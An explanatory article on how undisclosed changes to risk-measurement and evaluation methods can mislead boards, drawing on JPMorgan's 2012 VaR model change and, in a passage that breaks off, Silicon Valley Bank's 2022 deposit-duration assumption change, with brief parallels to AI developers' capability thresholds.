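# Undisclosed changes to evaluation methods and the reliability of board oversight

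## How a change of method can mislead a board

An undisclosed method change occurs when an organisation changes how it measures or tests a risk and the people who oversee the organisation do not learn of the change. The method includes everything that produces the result: the formula, the assumptions, the scenario, the tasks in a test, the rule for scoring them and the threshold used to interpret the score. Changing any one of these can alter the result while the risk stays the same, or keep the result steady while the risk grows.

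Boards of directors, board committees, trusts and public supervisors all face this problem because they seldom observe a risk directly. The directors of a bank or an AI developer read figures that somebody else has produced, rather than inspecting each trade or running the tests themselves. An oversight body is any group that must supervise management through management's own reports. A method change is undisclosed when the oversight body in question does not know of it, even if managers, a regulator or the public do.

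### From a figure to a decision

Much of the vocabulary comes from banking, where supervisors have written down what they expect of directors. *Corporate governance* (2026), guidelines for banks from the Basel Committee, an international committee of bank supervisors, describes the board as "the body that supervises management". Together with senior management and the chief risk officer, directors set the bank's risk appetite, the total amount and types of risk it is willing to take. The chief risk officer then translates that appetite into limits, which are ceilings on reported risk figures. Crossing a limit should lead to action. The Basel Committee wants banks to set rules beforehand for how staff report a breach upwards, when the board is told and what happens to people who took excessive risk. If managers decide to stay above a limit temporarily, the risk function should report that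 exemption to the board too.

Limits strongly influence what directors discuss. If the limit is 100, a figure of 101 triggers a notice and a discussion, while a figure of 99 appears only as a line in a table.

Some AI developers have adopted a similar arrangement. They publish safety frameworks, which are policies that tie evaluation results to safeguards and release decisions. These frameworks usually contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards to an AI model (a trained AI system) or hold back its release. A release can go ahead if the model's test result is below the threshold, but otherwise it faces conditions or a delay.

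In both settings, the people being supervised produce the figure. The Basel Committee makes senior management responsible for giving the board the information it needs, including the information directors use to judge senior management's performance. It lists matters that managers should report to directors, including changes in strategy, financial performance, breaches of limits, failures of internal control, legal concerns and issues raised by whistleblowers, but the list does not include changes of method. The committee does ask the risk management function to keep the board aware of the assumptions and possible shortcomings of the models the bank uses to estimate financial risk. That helps, but a director can know every assumption behind this quarter's figure without knowing that one of them has changed since last quarter.

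Banks have an independent risk function partly to reduce this dependence, with a chief risk officer who has direct access to the board and no responsibility for earning revenue. But the guidelines also make this officer responsible for improving the bank's risk models, so the officer, though independent of the traders, is not independent of the method. The committee also wants board reports to be concise so that detail does not overwhelm directors, and a note on methodology is easy to cut.

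### Separating the risk from the method

Some simple notation shows what a board loses when nobody tells it of a change. Let M0 be the old method and M1 the new one, x0 the state of affairs at the time of the earlier report and x1 the state of affairs now. The earlier report contained M0(x0), the old method applied to the old state, and the present report contains M1(x1). The change that the board sees is the difference between them, and adding and subtracting M0(x1) splits it into two parts:

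M1(x1) − M0(x0) = [M0(x1) − M0(x0)] + [M1(x1) − M0(x1)]

The first bracket measures the change in risk that the old method would have shown. The second measures the effect of switching methods while the world stays the same.

An invented bank has a risk limit of 100. Last quarter, the old method put its risk at 80. The bank's positions have since grown riskier, and the old method would now give 120, but analysts have replaced it with one that gives 60. For simplicity, this example assumes that the new method halves every figure, so it would have given 40 last quarter.

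| | Earlier state (x0) | Present state (x1) |
|---|---|---|
| Old method (M0) | 80 | 120 |
| New method (M1) | 40 | 60 |

The board sees the figure fall from 80 to 60, well under the limit of 100. Under the old method, it would have risen by 40 to 120, which is 20 over the limit. The change of method lowered the figure by 60, turning a rise of 40 into a reported fall of 20. An effect this large is plausible, since a new risk model roughly halved a reported risk figure at the US bank JPMorgan in 2012. An AI model's test score can also change a lot when only the scoring rule changes.

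Directors cannot work out the missing 120 from the 80 and 60 they have. Those figures fit a rise of 40 with a method effect of −60, but they fit a fall of 10 with a method effect of −10 equally well. To get M0(x1), someone has to apply the old method to the present state. Doing so alongside the new method on the same cases is called a parallel run. A bank can sometimes apply the old method later, if it has kept the old code and the data from that time. A survey can't be redone this way, because nobody can go back and ask households the old questions.

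Before the US Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced a redesigned version of the household survey behind the unemployment rate, it tested the new version alongside the old one. The test ran from July 1992 to December 1993 on a separate sample about one-fifth the size of the regular one. After comparing the two surveys' annual averages for 1993, the bureau expected the new questionnaire and collection methods alone to raise the measured unemployment rate by 0.45 percentage points.

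Restatement, which is easy to confuse with a parallel run, means recalculating earlier results with the new method to make the series comparable. It supplies M1(x0). Miller's *What Would the Unemployment Rate Have Been* restates the American figures in this way, estimating what the rate would have been from September 1992 if the redesigned survey had already been in place. For the invented bank, restatement gives 40 and then 60, so the board would learn that risk had risen by half, but it would not learn of the breach, because the limit of 100 belongs to the old scale. Restatement may also be impossible. Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* warns auditors that a company may be unable to construct the necessary data for the previous year.

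An estimate can replace a parallel run, but it is less reliable. Tiller and Welch (1994), in *Predicting the National Unemployment Rate that the "old" CPS Would Have Produced*, used statistical models to extend the pre-1994 series and estimate M0(x1), what the old survey would have shown in 1994. But extrapolation relies on the past behaviour of the series, and a board most needs M0(x1) when something has just departed from past behaviour.

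Banks already publish figures that separate changes in their assets from changes in method. The Bank for International Settlements has a disclosure template for banks that use their own internal ratings to calculate credit risk. Every quarter, these banks must explain the movement in their risk-weighted assets, the total of their assets scaled by riskiness, on which capital requirements depend. They report changes in the size and quality of the assets on separate lines from "model updates", and use a further line for changes in calculation that follow from regulatory policy. Each bank makes its own reasonable estimate of the split, so readers still depend on the bank's honesty about how much of the movement came from changes in method.

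The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Quantitative and qualitative disclosures about market risk* (2013) requires a company to explain why it changed its risk model or assumptions if the change has a material effect. The company must also either restate the previous year's figures by the new method or add figures for both years by the old one. If the invented bank restated, investors would see 40 and 60, and no figure above 100. They would see 80 and 120 beside the new 60 if the bank added the old figures instead.

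### Four kinds of damage

The directors of the invented bank believe that risk fell by a quarter when it rose by half, so they may let the traders expand. The table also wrongly shows the bank complying with its limit, at 60 against a limit of 100, so no notice of a breach goes out. One of these harms can occur without the other. If the new method had given 110, the board would have heard of a breach but still underestimated the rise.

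A longer-lasting harm is that the same limit now allows larger positions than the board approved. The directors set the limit at 100 under the old method. If the new method halves every figure, the bank can grow its positions until the old method would have shown 200. To keep the original ceiling, the board would have to cut the limit to 50, which the present figure of 60 already exceeds. In practice, a new method usually shrinks the figures for some positions more than others. No single conversion can then restore the original limit, and traders have a reason to move into the positions whose figures shrink most.

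The remaining kind of damage is an approval that covers a method no longer in use. A board, validator or supervisor examined and accepted M0, and the approval stays on file while the analysts use M1. This damage can occur even if the result doesn't change. The methods might agree closely on the day of the switch and diverge in the first crisis. An oversight body at an AI developer is in the same position if it has approved one set of tests and the staff run another.

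A change of method can also cause false alarm. If the Bureau of Labor Statistics had introduced its new questionnaire without announcing it, readers could have mistaken the expected half-point rise in the unemployment rate for a worsening labour market. A board that made a similar mistake might cut back sound business, or get used to ignoring rises.

### Improvements, errors and changes sought for their result

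A board cannot tell from the two figures in its report why the method changed. Some changes are honest improvements. Polivka and Miller's *The CPS After the Redesign* (1995) reports that the new American survey was meant to improve the quality and widen the range of the data, and that it also altered many of the estimates. Other changes are errors, such as a wrong formula or a category of positions that drops out of the calculation. Still others happen because someone wanted a particular answer and looked for a method that would give it.

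Proving that last motive in a single case usually takes documents or testimony, but a pattern across many institutions can be informative. In *Modeling Your Stress Away*, Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018) examined the European stress tests of 2014 and 2016, in which banks projected their own credit losses under a crisis scenario written by supervisors. They estimated how the new scenario would have changed each bank's losses, holding the bank's risk models constant and allowing for changes in the riskiness of its loans. The banks with the largest estimated increases also had the largest reductions from changes to their risk models. Honest improvements to the models could lower some banks' projected losses, but it is hard to see why the reductions would be largest where the new scenario raised losses most. In *How EU banks modelled their stress away*, Niepmann and Stebunovs call this manipulation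 by some banks. Their finding depends on a reconstruction of what the earlier risk models would have projected, and it does not prove that any particular bank manipulated its results.

An undisclosed change of method can mislead a board even when the new method is more accurate. Suppose the invented bank's new method is right and the old one always overstated the risk by a factor of two. Last quarter's reported figure of 80 should have been 40, and this quarter's figure of 60 is correct. Risk has risen, but the board sees a fall because nobody has corrected last quarter's figure.

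Compliance is harder to judge because it depends on why the directors set the limit at 100. If 100 was the largest loss they thought the bank could bear, the bank is within its limit and has more room than anyone thought. If they knew roughly what positions produced a figure of 100 under the old method and wanted no more than that, the limit should now be 50. Only the directors can say which they meant, and they have no reason to do so unless someone tells them the method has changed.

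### Change control, and who hears of a change

Organisations try to manage these problems through change control, in which staff propose, test, approve, record and report a method change. This commonly includes independent validation, where people who neither built the method nor gain from its results check it. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is non-binding advice for large US banks, validation generally comes before a risk model's first use. If urgent business needs force an earlier start, sound practice includes telling "relevant stakeholders" about the limitations, a term that may or may not include directors. The Federal Reserve also expects people who challenge a model to have expertise, independence and enough standing to get changes made. But validators normally check whether the new method is sound, and even a sound method can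 mislead a board.

Since directors cannot review every correction, change control also needs a materiality threshold, a size of effect above which staff must report a change or seek approval for it. That effect is the second bracket, so staff need to run both methods to apply the threshold properly. Judging a change by how small it looks is unsafe. Central Banking's *Stress tests vulnerable to ‘model risk’* covers research for Germany's central bank in which Grundke, Pliszka and Tuchscherer found that small modifications to a stress-test model can lead to very large differences in the results. Small effects also add up. With a 5% threshold, five successive changes that each lower the figure by 4% would take the invented bank from 120 to just under 98, below its limit, without any report to the board.

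When staff change a method, whom they tell matters as much as whether they tell anyone. Managers who know of the change can document it, but the board is supposed to test their reports. Directors can ask for the figure under the old method and reset the limit. A supervisor can object to the new method or demand more capital, but may also consent to it without the directors learning that their limit has in effect moved. Publication reaches investors, but a director may sign off an annual report that contains a note on methodology without connecting the note to the limit.

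Late disclosure can also mislead a board. If the board hears of a change a quarter late, it has already made that quarter's decisions without knowing about it. Under the New Zealand government's training guide *managing data changes for comparison over time*, officials must tell users about substantial changes of method before they release statistics based on them. In the UK, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Methods changes and official statistics* treats late discovery by users as one of the risks that producers have to reduce.

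Outsiders sometimes recognize that a better result comes from a change of method. Niepmann and Stebunovs found that when the 2016 European stress test results came out, share prices rose more for banks whose model changes had cut their projected losses more. The cost of insuring against those banks' default also rose more. Investors apparently expected the banks to face lower capital requirements, and did not take the lower projected losses mainly as a sign that the loans were safer.

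## JPMorgan in 2012: a new risk model halves the reported risk

In 2012 the US bank JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives that a small team traded from London. The positions were so large that other traders nicknamed the man who ran them, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale. In January, before almost all the losses, the bank replaced the risk model it used for these trades, which halved the reported risk overnight. The fullest account is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a 300-page bipartisan staff report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which obtained the bank's internal emails and risk reports.

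### Value-at-risk and the credit portfolio

The figure that halved was value-at-risk, or VaR, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. JPMorgan used a one-day VaR at the 95% level. If L is the loss over the next trading day, this VaR is the amount V for which

P(L > V) = 5%

A VaR of $95 million therefore means that the portfolio should lose more than $95 million on about one trading day in twenty. It does not measure how much more. Analysts estimate VaR from past price movements and how those movements tend to offset or reinforce each other. They must decide how much history to use, how to fill gaps in the data and how closely related two similar contracts are, so two competent teams can produce different figures for the same positions. A one-day figure also takes little account of how hard it is to exit a position that is too large for its market, because selling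 it takes weeks and pushes the price down.

The trades belonged to the Chief Investment Office (CIO), the part of JPMorgan that invested deposits the bank had not lent out. Its Synthetic Credit Portfolio consisted of credit derivatives. These work much like insurance, in that one side pays a regular premium and the other pays out if a company defaults on its debts. The bank described the portfolio as a hedge, meaning it should gain when the bank's loans lost value. According to the Senate report, the portfolio covered a net $51 billion of debt at the start of 2012 and $157 billion by the end of March.

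The CIO had a VaR limit of $95 million, and the whole bank had a limit of $125 million. The bank's limit was not the sum of the limits for each business, because a bad day in one business often coincides with a good day in another. A single office could therefore push the whole bank over its limit, as the CIO did in January.

### January 2012

On 16 January the CIO's VaR exceeded its $95 million limit, and the bank's total VaR exceeded its $125 million limit. The bank-wide breach lasted four days. The bank sent notices of it to Jamie Dimon, its chairman and chief executive, and to the Operating Committee, its most senior management group. The notices listed the credit portfolio as the main cause. According to them, the CIO had developed an improved risk model that was likely to be approved by the end of the month and would cut the CIO's VaR by 44% to $57 million, based on its positions on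 18 January.

By 23 January, Dimon and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, had approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit from $125 million to $140 million, due to expire on 31 January. Raising a limit for a few days while waiting for a correction is defensible if the correction is sound. It also meant that managers responded to the breach by waiting for a new way to measure risk, while traders kept adding to the portfolio. The CIO's VaR continued to rise, reaching $132 million, 39% over the office's own limit.

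The bank's reviewers approved the new risk model on 30 January. The CIO's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, and both breaches ended without the CIO having to sell anything.

A forecast of $57 million after a 44% cut implies that the old risk model gave about $102 million for 18 January. Together with the figures at the switch, this fills in all four cells of the comparison that an oversight body needs, in millions of dollars:

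| | 18 January | Switch on 30 January |
|---|---|---|
| Old risk model | about 102 | 132 |
| New risk model | 57 | 66 |

Under both risk models, the portfolio became riskier in those twelve days, by about 30% on the old measure and 16% on the new. But the reported figure fell from 102 to 66, so anyone who saw only that series would have concluded that risk had fallen by a third. The fall of 36 combines a rise of 30 in risk, as measured by the old model, with a reduction of 66 from switching models.

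The new model's risk figure was 56% of the old model's on 18 January and 50% at the switch. The gap may have widened because the new model reduced reported risk most for the positions the traders were adding, although analysts may also have changed the model between the forecast and the approval. In either case, the 44% reduction given in the notices understated the 50% reduction at the switch.

The CIO's limit stayed at $95 million after the model changed. At the ratio of 30 January, that limit now allowed positions to which the old model would have given a VaR of $190 million, twice what the bank had permitted a month earlier. Nobody had to argue for this doubling, because the stated limit had not changed. To keep the original ceiling, the bank would have had to lower the limit to about $48 million, and the portfolio was already well above that.

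### Who built the risk model, and why

Patrick Hagan, a mathematician who worked for the CIO in London, built the new risk model. He had not built a VaR model before. The bank's internal Management Task Force, which investigated the losses and reported in January 2013, found that he also had too little support for the job. His position matters as much as his experience because the office whose limit was at stake wrote the formula used to determine whether it was over the limit.

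The CIO wanted to change the model for two reasons. First, it believed the old model overstated the losses the portfolio could suffer, an explanation the bank later gave to Senate investigators. Second, to address capital, senior management had told the CIO to reduce risk-weighted assets, which are calculated partly from VaR. The straightforward way was to close positions, but the CIO estimated that closing enough of them could cost around $500 million. A December 2011 CIO plan proposed cutting risk-weighted assets by $13 billion, including $7 billion through changes to risk models.

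That plan is unusually direct evidence of motive. Niepmann and Stebunovs, in their work on European stress tests, had to infer from a pattern across many banks that some of them were choosing methods for the results they produced. At the CIO, more than half of a target depended on changing how the bank measured the assets, and staff had written the amount down before anyone had approved the new VaR model. The analysts may have sincerely believed that the old measure was too high, but they also had a strong interest in believing it. Once the plan depended on the reduction, a finding that the old risk model had been about right would have left it several billion dollars short of its target.

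A separate team, the Model Review Group, had to approve the new risk model. Its reviewers saw weaknesses but approved it on condition that the CIO carry out plans to address them, which included automating the calculation. The CIO did not complete the work, and the model stayed in use. The task force found signs that pressure from the CIO had sped up the review and may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook the operational flaws.

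JPMorgan also approved the new model without a proper parallel run. Lesley Daniels Webster, the bank's head of market risk until 2005, told Treasury & Risk (2012) that staff usually tested a new risk model in parallel with the old one for about three months before using it. Another former JPMorgan risk manager interviewed for the article thought that a change big enough to halve VaR would probably need the chief risk officer's approval, especially for an unusually large portfolio.

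A run of that length starting on 30 January would have lasted until the end of April, covering the weeks in which the portfolio grew towards its peak. The bank could have compared the old and new risk models' figures every day. The forecast of 44% was no substitute, because it compared the models on only one day's positions. Managers could learn from it how large the change would be, but not whether the lower figure was right.

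The calculation ran through a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff had to copy data from one to the next by hand. When the task force's experts examined the spreadsheets after the losses, they found an error in a formula that measured how much a rate had moved. Hagan had intended to subtract the old rate from the new one and divide the result by the average of the two, but the spreadsheet divided by their sum. The sum is twice the average, so the formula gave half the correct figure for every movement. If a rate rose from 2% to 3%, for instance, the formula gave 20% (1 ÷ 5) instead of 40% (1 ÷ 2.5).

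Smaller movements mean lower estimated volatility and so a lower VaR. The task force did not conclude that this error alone explains why the CIO's VaR halved. It could not establish when the error entered the spreadsheets, whether it affected every instrument or how far changes in the estimated correlations offset it.

These errors weaken the claim that the new risk model corrected an excess of caution, and the bank withdrew that model in May and went back to the old one. But the errors don't prove that the old model was accurate. Analysts usually check a risk model's accuracy with a back-test, which counts the days on which losses exceeded the VaR. At the 95% level, there should be about 12 or 13 such days in a year of 250 trading days. If there are hardly any, the model is too cautious, and if there are 25, it is too lax. A quarter should produce only about three, too few to tell a good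 model from a bad one with any confidence. The task force found that the Model Review Group had required only limited back-testing.

### The Comprehensive Risk Measure

While its new VaR model was going through approval, the CIO was also disputing a second figure, the Comprehensive Risk Measure. New capital rules required banks to introduce this measure, which estimates the annual loss that a portfolio of credit derivatives should exceed in only one year in a thousand (the 99.9% level). It feeds into risk-weighted assets, as VaR does, but the CIO didn't control it, because quantitative analysts elsewhere in the bank had built it.

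The results for the credit portfolio rose sharply in the first weeks of 2012, and the CIO attacked the analysts' method. Someone in the CIO wrote, "We need to win on the methodology". In late February the measure reached $6.3 billion. Peter Weiland, the CIO's senior market risk officer, wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage" because they were two to three times what the office had seen before. In a March email titled "Optimizing regulatory capital", Hagan suggested dividing the portfolio between two capital measures to minimize the total charge.

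The Senate investigators point out that the $6.3 billion estimate was close to the final loss of $6.2 billion. The match is partly luck, because the estimate applied to the positions held in February, and the traders added to them for another month. The estimate was also a threshold for losses in a very rare year, not a forecast for 2012. Still, a loss of roughly that size within months does not support the view that the measure was several times too high.

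A risk measure ought to double or triple when a portfolio is growing very fast. Weiland also took the size of the increase as evidence against the method, when a look at the positions would have offered another explanation. When the new VaR model halved the VaR, the size of that change did not lead the bank to stop the model.

### Who knew of the change

Managers all the way up to Dimon knew about the new risk model. Ina Drew ran the CIO, and its risk staff followed the project closely. The Model Review Group had approved the model. Hogan and Dimon had received the forecast of its effect when they raised the bank-wide limit, and the members of the Operating Committee had received it too. Anyone who remembered reading that forecast a week or two earlier could not have mistaken the fall in VaR for a reduction in the portfolio.

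The bank's main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, was also in a position to ask questions. Senate investigators criticised its examiners for failing to follow up limit breaches shown in the bank's routine reports to them.

What the directors knew is harder to establish. Dimon was chairman of the board, but he heard of the new risk model in January as chief executive, from people who worked for him. The other directors were there to supervise him, so his knowledge does not count as the board's unless he passed it on.

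The Risk Policy Committee, the directors responsible for overseeing the bank's risk management, was the most important body. In May 2012 the board set up a Review Committee, with its own counsel and expert adviser, to examine what had gone wrong. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), which summarises the findings, lists a recommendation that the Risk Policy Committee get "more systematic reporting" on the main dangers of relying on risk models and on how the bank approves and governs them. The same recommendation covers the setting of significant limits and the response when a business exceeds them. The Review Committee also wanted the Risk Policy Committee to get clearer presentations about the main risks in each line of business.

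The directors' request suggests that they had not been getting full and regular reports of changes to risk models. They may have been, because the board was already following some of the recommendations, according to the filing, which does not identify them. The filing also does not record whether the Risk Policy Committee heard about the 44% forecast or the halving of the reported risk.

Other accounts suggest that the directors did not know, though they concern the losses in general more than the risk model. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the subcommittee, told reporters that most of the problems did not reach the top level of the bank, according to the Los Angeles Times (2013). However, the January breach and the forecast did reach the chief executive. Financial Advisor, in an article on the bank's reviews, reported the board's view that the dangers in the credit portfolio "weren't elevated".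 The outside directors probably did not know in January that a change of method had ended the breach, but these accounts do not prove it, whereas the evidence that managers knew comes from dated emails.

According to Fortune (2013), the Review Committee concluded that the board's practices in 2012 had not fallen "below the standard required of directors" and had not caused the losses. The task force's report found that Dimon should have more thoroughly tested what his executives told him, but that he had been right to rely on them to deal with their concerns or bring them to him. Harvey Pitt, a former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, told the magazine that hiring outside law firms did not make such reviews less biased as long as the bank's employees directed them. His criticism fits the task force, which was a management body, better than the Review Committee, which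 did its own interviews. But the Review Committee's members were directors judging their own board, and they agreed with the substance of the task force's report.

Later in 2013, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that senior management had communicated inadequately with the board's Audit Committee, which oversees the accounts. That finding concerned the values that traders had assigned to their positions, not the risk model. In April 2012 the bank's trading partners were disputing those values by large amounts, and by early May internal reviews had alerted senior managers to serious problems in the CIO unit that was supposed to check them. The managers were concerned enough to recommend delaying the quarterly report. The SEC's order shows that a board committee received incomplete information about the same portfolio that spring, but it does not establish what any committee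 was told about VaR, so it does not prove that the board never heard of the new risk model.

### April and May: what investors saw

On 6 April newspapers reported that a JPMorgan trader in London was moving the credit markets. When the bank published its first-quarter results a week later, Dimon dismissed the reports as "a tempest in a teapot". The earnings release listed the CIO's average VaR as $67 million for the quarter and $69 million for the previous quarter, without mentioning that the bank had changed the risk model. An investor worried by the newspaper stories could have checked the release and seen that the CIO's reported risk had fallen slightly.

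On 10 May the bank filed its quarterly report and announced a loss of about $2 billion on the portfolio. The filing listed the CIO's average VaR for the same three months as $129 million, because the bank had dropped the new risk model and recalculated the quarter with the old one. The bank had earlier reported a slight fall in the average, from $69 million to $67 million. The recalculated figure was instead a rise of 87%, and it was far above the CIO's $95 million limit. When an analyst asked Dimon that day why the bank had originally changed the model, he answered that it updates such models constantly. He did not mention the January breach or the target for risk-weighted assets.

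The bank argued that it had owed investors no disclosure in April. The US rule requiring companies to explain material changes to their risk models applies to periodic reports, and the bank had reversed the change by the time its quarterly report was due. That report used the same model as earlier years' reports, so on the bank's reading there was no change to explain.

This argument may be correct on a narrow reading of the rule, but it doesn't help investors who bought or held shares between 13 April and 10 May because they relied on a figure about half what the old method would have given. It would also allow a bank to use a flattering method for most of a quarter, publish the result in an earnings release and avoid any explanation by switching back before the filing. The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, noted concerns that the change in reporting had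 not adequately disclosed the risks. Dimon has denied misleading shareholders about the extent of the problems.

A duty to tell the public arises at fixed dates and depends on the wording of a rule. Whichever side of this legal argument is right, directors needed the old model's figure in January and February, when the CIO was deciding how much more to buy.

The May recalculation also shows that the bank had kept what it needed to produce the old figure. It could have given managers and directors both numbers at any point in the quarter.

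### How far the change caused the loss

In May 2012 *JP Morgan's 'London whale' losses spark VAR debate*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reported that experts disagreed about whether VaR had contributed to the losses. A news report that the advocacy group Better Markets reposted in 2013 said it had, calling the loss "fueled by the adoption of a formula that understated risks".

The timing supports the accomplices' case up to a point. The new risk model took effect on 30 January, and Drew ordered the traders to stop on 23 March. The CIO did much of the buying between those dates, while its VaR was well under the limit. Losses were about $100 million in January and had reached roughly $720 million by the end of March. Nearly nine-tenths of the final loss came after that, on positions the CIO already held. Had the bank kept the old model and enforced the $95 million limit, the CIO would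 have had to shrink the portfolio in February instead of enlarging it.

The weak point in that argument is its assumption that the bank would have enforced the VaR limit. In January, while the old risk model was still in use, the bank raised the bank-wide limit instead of making the CIO sell, and the office kept buying until its VaR reached $132 million. Other measures still worked after the bank switched models. One tracked how much the portfolio would gain or lose from a small movement in the price of credit insurance, and the CIO was over the limit on that measure by 100% in January and by more than 1,000% in April. Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the portfolio's various limits between January and the end of April, and managers mostly treated them as faults in the limits. They might well have treated a continuing breach of the VaR limit the same way, by granting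 repeated extensions.

Even the old VaR was a poor guide to how much the bank could lose. Its average of $129 million a day did not indicate that a $6.2 billion loss was possible, because a one-day measure largely leaves out the difficulty of selling a position that everyone in the market knows about. Dimon had said in 2009 that he didn't pay much attention to VaR, according to Treasury & Risk. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), an early summary by the bank's own investigators, emphasised poor judgement, execution and escalation in the CIO during the first quarter rather than VaR.

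The new risk model did not start the strategy, because the traders had begun buying before the change, for reasons unrelated to VaR. But it removed the one breach that had reached the chief executive and required his signature. Under the old model, the temporary limit would have expired on 31 January with the CIO still far above its own ceiling. Somebody senior would have had to approve a higher limit again, perhaps every few weeks, as the portfolio grew. Those requests might not have stopped the CIO, but each would have been a chance to ask why the figure was still rising and to catch the problem early. A permanent increase of that size would also have been a natural matter for the Risk Policy Committee. The change of method probably made the loss larger, though nobody can calculate by how much.

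### Recommendations and a fourth risk model

The Senate subcommittee concluded that a fall in measured risk should sometimes raise suspicion. It recommended that federal regulators require banks to tell them about any risk or capital model that, once in use, materially lowers a trading portfolio's apparent risk or capital requirement, and that the regulators investigate it. The recommendation addresses a gap in JPMorgan's procedures, which required notices to the whole Operating Committee when VaR rose past a limit but no action when it fell by half. However, it would involve only the regulator, not the directors. A regulator could investigate and accept a model that halved measured risk without the board learning that its limit now allowed twice as much risk.

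The directors approved all of the Review Committee's recommendations. The Risk Policy Committee gained a say in hiring and firing the chief risk officer, in addition to the regular reports on risk models, and the internal auditors were to examine the risk management function more systematically. The board also cut Dimon's total pay for 2012 to $11.5 million, half of what he had received for 2011. More regular reports would have helped in January 2012 if they had shown the old and new figures side by side. The directors would have learned very little from a notice stating only that the Model Review Group had approved an improved risk model.

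In the first quarter of 2013 JPMorgan changed the VaR calculation for the credit derivatives again. According to the report that Better Markets reposted, this was at least the fourth risk model for the portfolio since January 2012. This time the bank disclosed the change and gave consistency with similar products in the investment bank as the reason. It called the effect on average VaR "insignificant", but it was referring to VaR for the whole fixed-income business and for the investment bank's trading and credit portfolio. Even a large change to a single portfolio's figure can be hard to see in totals of that size.

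## Silicon Valley Bank in 2022: one changed assumption removes a limit breach

In 2012 JPMorgan replaced an entire risk model. In 2022 Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology companies and their investors, changed only one assumption in its model, about how long customers would leave their money on deposit. This lowered the reported interest rate risk and temporarily ended a long-running limit breach. The bank failed in March 2023 after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day.

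In April 2023, the bank's main federal supervisor, the Federal Reserve (2023), published a review that blames the bank's managers and directors as well as the Federal Reserve's own supervisors. The Federal Reserve's independent inspector general published its *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023) in September. The bank shared senior officers and board committees with its parent company, SVB Financial Group, so the findings about oversight largely apply to both.

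### Economic value of equity

The figure in breach was the bank's economic value of equity, or EVE. This is the present value of the payments a bank expects to receive on its assets, less the present value of the payments it expects to make on its liabilities:

EVE = PV(assets) − PV(liabilities)

The present value of a future payment falls when interest rates rise, because money held today could earn more in the meantime. A bank measures its exposure by recalculating EVE as if rates had suddenly risen, for instance by one percentage point, and it sets a limit on how far EVE may fall.

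The size of the drop depends on duration, which is roughly the average time until the payments are due. A one-percentage-point rise in rates lowers a present value by about 1% for each year of duration. A bond's contract fixes its payment dates, but customers can withdraw most deposits at any time, so the bank has to estimate how long the money will stay.

A fall in the value of deposits helps the bank. If customers leave their money in accounts that pay little or nothing while market rates rise, the bank keeps a cheap source of funds. The longer the bank assumes these deposits will stay, the larger the gain it can set against the loss on its assets.

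Suppose a small bank owns bonds worth 100 with a duration of five years, and has deposits with a present value of 90. Its EVE is 10. Its limit says that a one-point rise in rates may not reduce EVE by more than 20%. The change in EVE is approximately

−(duration of assets × assets − duration of deposits × deposits) × change in rates

| Assumed duration of deposits | Fall in value of bonds | Fall in value of deposits | EVE after the rise | Reported loss of EVE |
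|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5.0 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 32% |
| 4 years | 5.0 | 3.6 | 8.6 | 14% |

Changing the assumption from two years to four ends the breach, although the bank has the same bonds and the same depositors as before. (The example keeps the deposits at 90 before the rise in both rows. In a full calculation, a longer assumed stay would also lower the starting value of deposits that pay no interest.)

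Either figure could be right, depending on how long customers keep their money in the bank. If they withdraw it after an average of one year, the loss is 41%, larger than the bank reported under either assumption.

### Years in breach

Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, as investors put large sums into start-ups, which deposited the money at the bank. By the end of 2022, 94% of its deposits were uninsured, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the review. The bank invested much of the deposited money in government-backed mortgage securities, mostly with maturities of ten years or more. These securities carried little risk of default but would lose value if interest rates rose.

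The bank classed most of its securities as held to maturity, which let it carry them on its balance sheet at cost. It had to disclose any fall in their market value. The fall counted in EVE but did not reduce the bank's reported equity.

According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, the bank had breached its limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. The bank had an inner and an outer limit for EVE, and one of its own charts shows EVE in breach for most of the period between September 2020 and October 2022.

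A breach of the outer limit should have led officers to write a plan for reducing the risk. In August 2026 a federal judge, Beth Labson Freeman, found that they never did (Legge, *Court Finds FDIC-R Entitled to Fully Offset SVB Financial Trust’s $1.71B Deposit*). She also accepted an expert's analysis showing that the bank, while in breach, added $32.7 billion of long-term, fixed-rate securities in the first three quarters of 2021 alone.

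### The change of April 2022

The most detailed account of how the change came about comes from a lawsuit that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and took over the failed bank, filed in January 2025 against 17 former officers and directors. According to bankregblog's *FDIC Lays Out a Case Against Former SVB Officers and Directors*, the FDIC alleges that members of the bank's asset-liability committee discussed the breaches in 2021 and the possibility of changing the deposit assumptions to lower the figure artificially. The bank hired a consultancy, Curinos, to advise on those assumptions. In January 2022 the bank's Risk Committee received a report that proposed "managing EVE sensitivity through deposit modeling".

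These are a plaintiff's allegations, but the review broadly supports them on motive, concluding that the bank changed the assumption in response to the breaches. The Washington Post (2023), citing anonymous former employees, also reported that executives changed the risk model's assumptions despite some staff members' concerns.

In April 2022 the bank lengthened the assumed duration of its deposits, based on a consultant's deposit study and an analysis by its own staff. A bank can properly revise such an assumption, and one with loyal customers might have good reason to expect deposits to stay. The inspector general found that the bank's managers and its supervisors both seemed to assume its customers were loyal.

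But the evidence for the new assumption was weak, and *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's review, calls it unsubstantiated. Much of the money had arrived recently, so the bank had little history from which to estimate how long it would stay. Its start-up customers were unusual, so other banks' experience was a poor substitute. The bank also lengthened its estimate when it had reason to shorten it. Rates were rising quickly, which gave customers a reason to move money out of accounts that paid no interest, and technology companies were already drawing down their balances in the same quarter.

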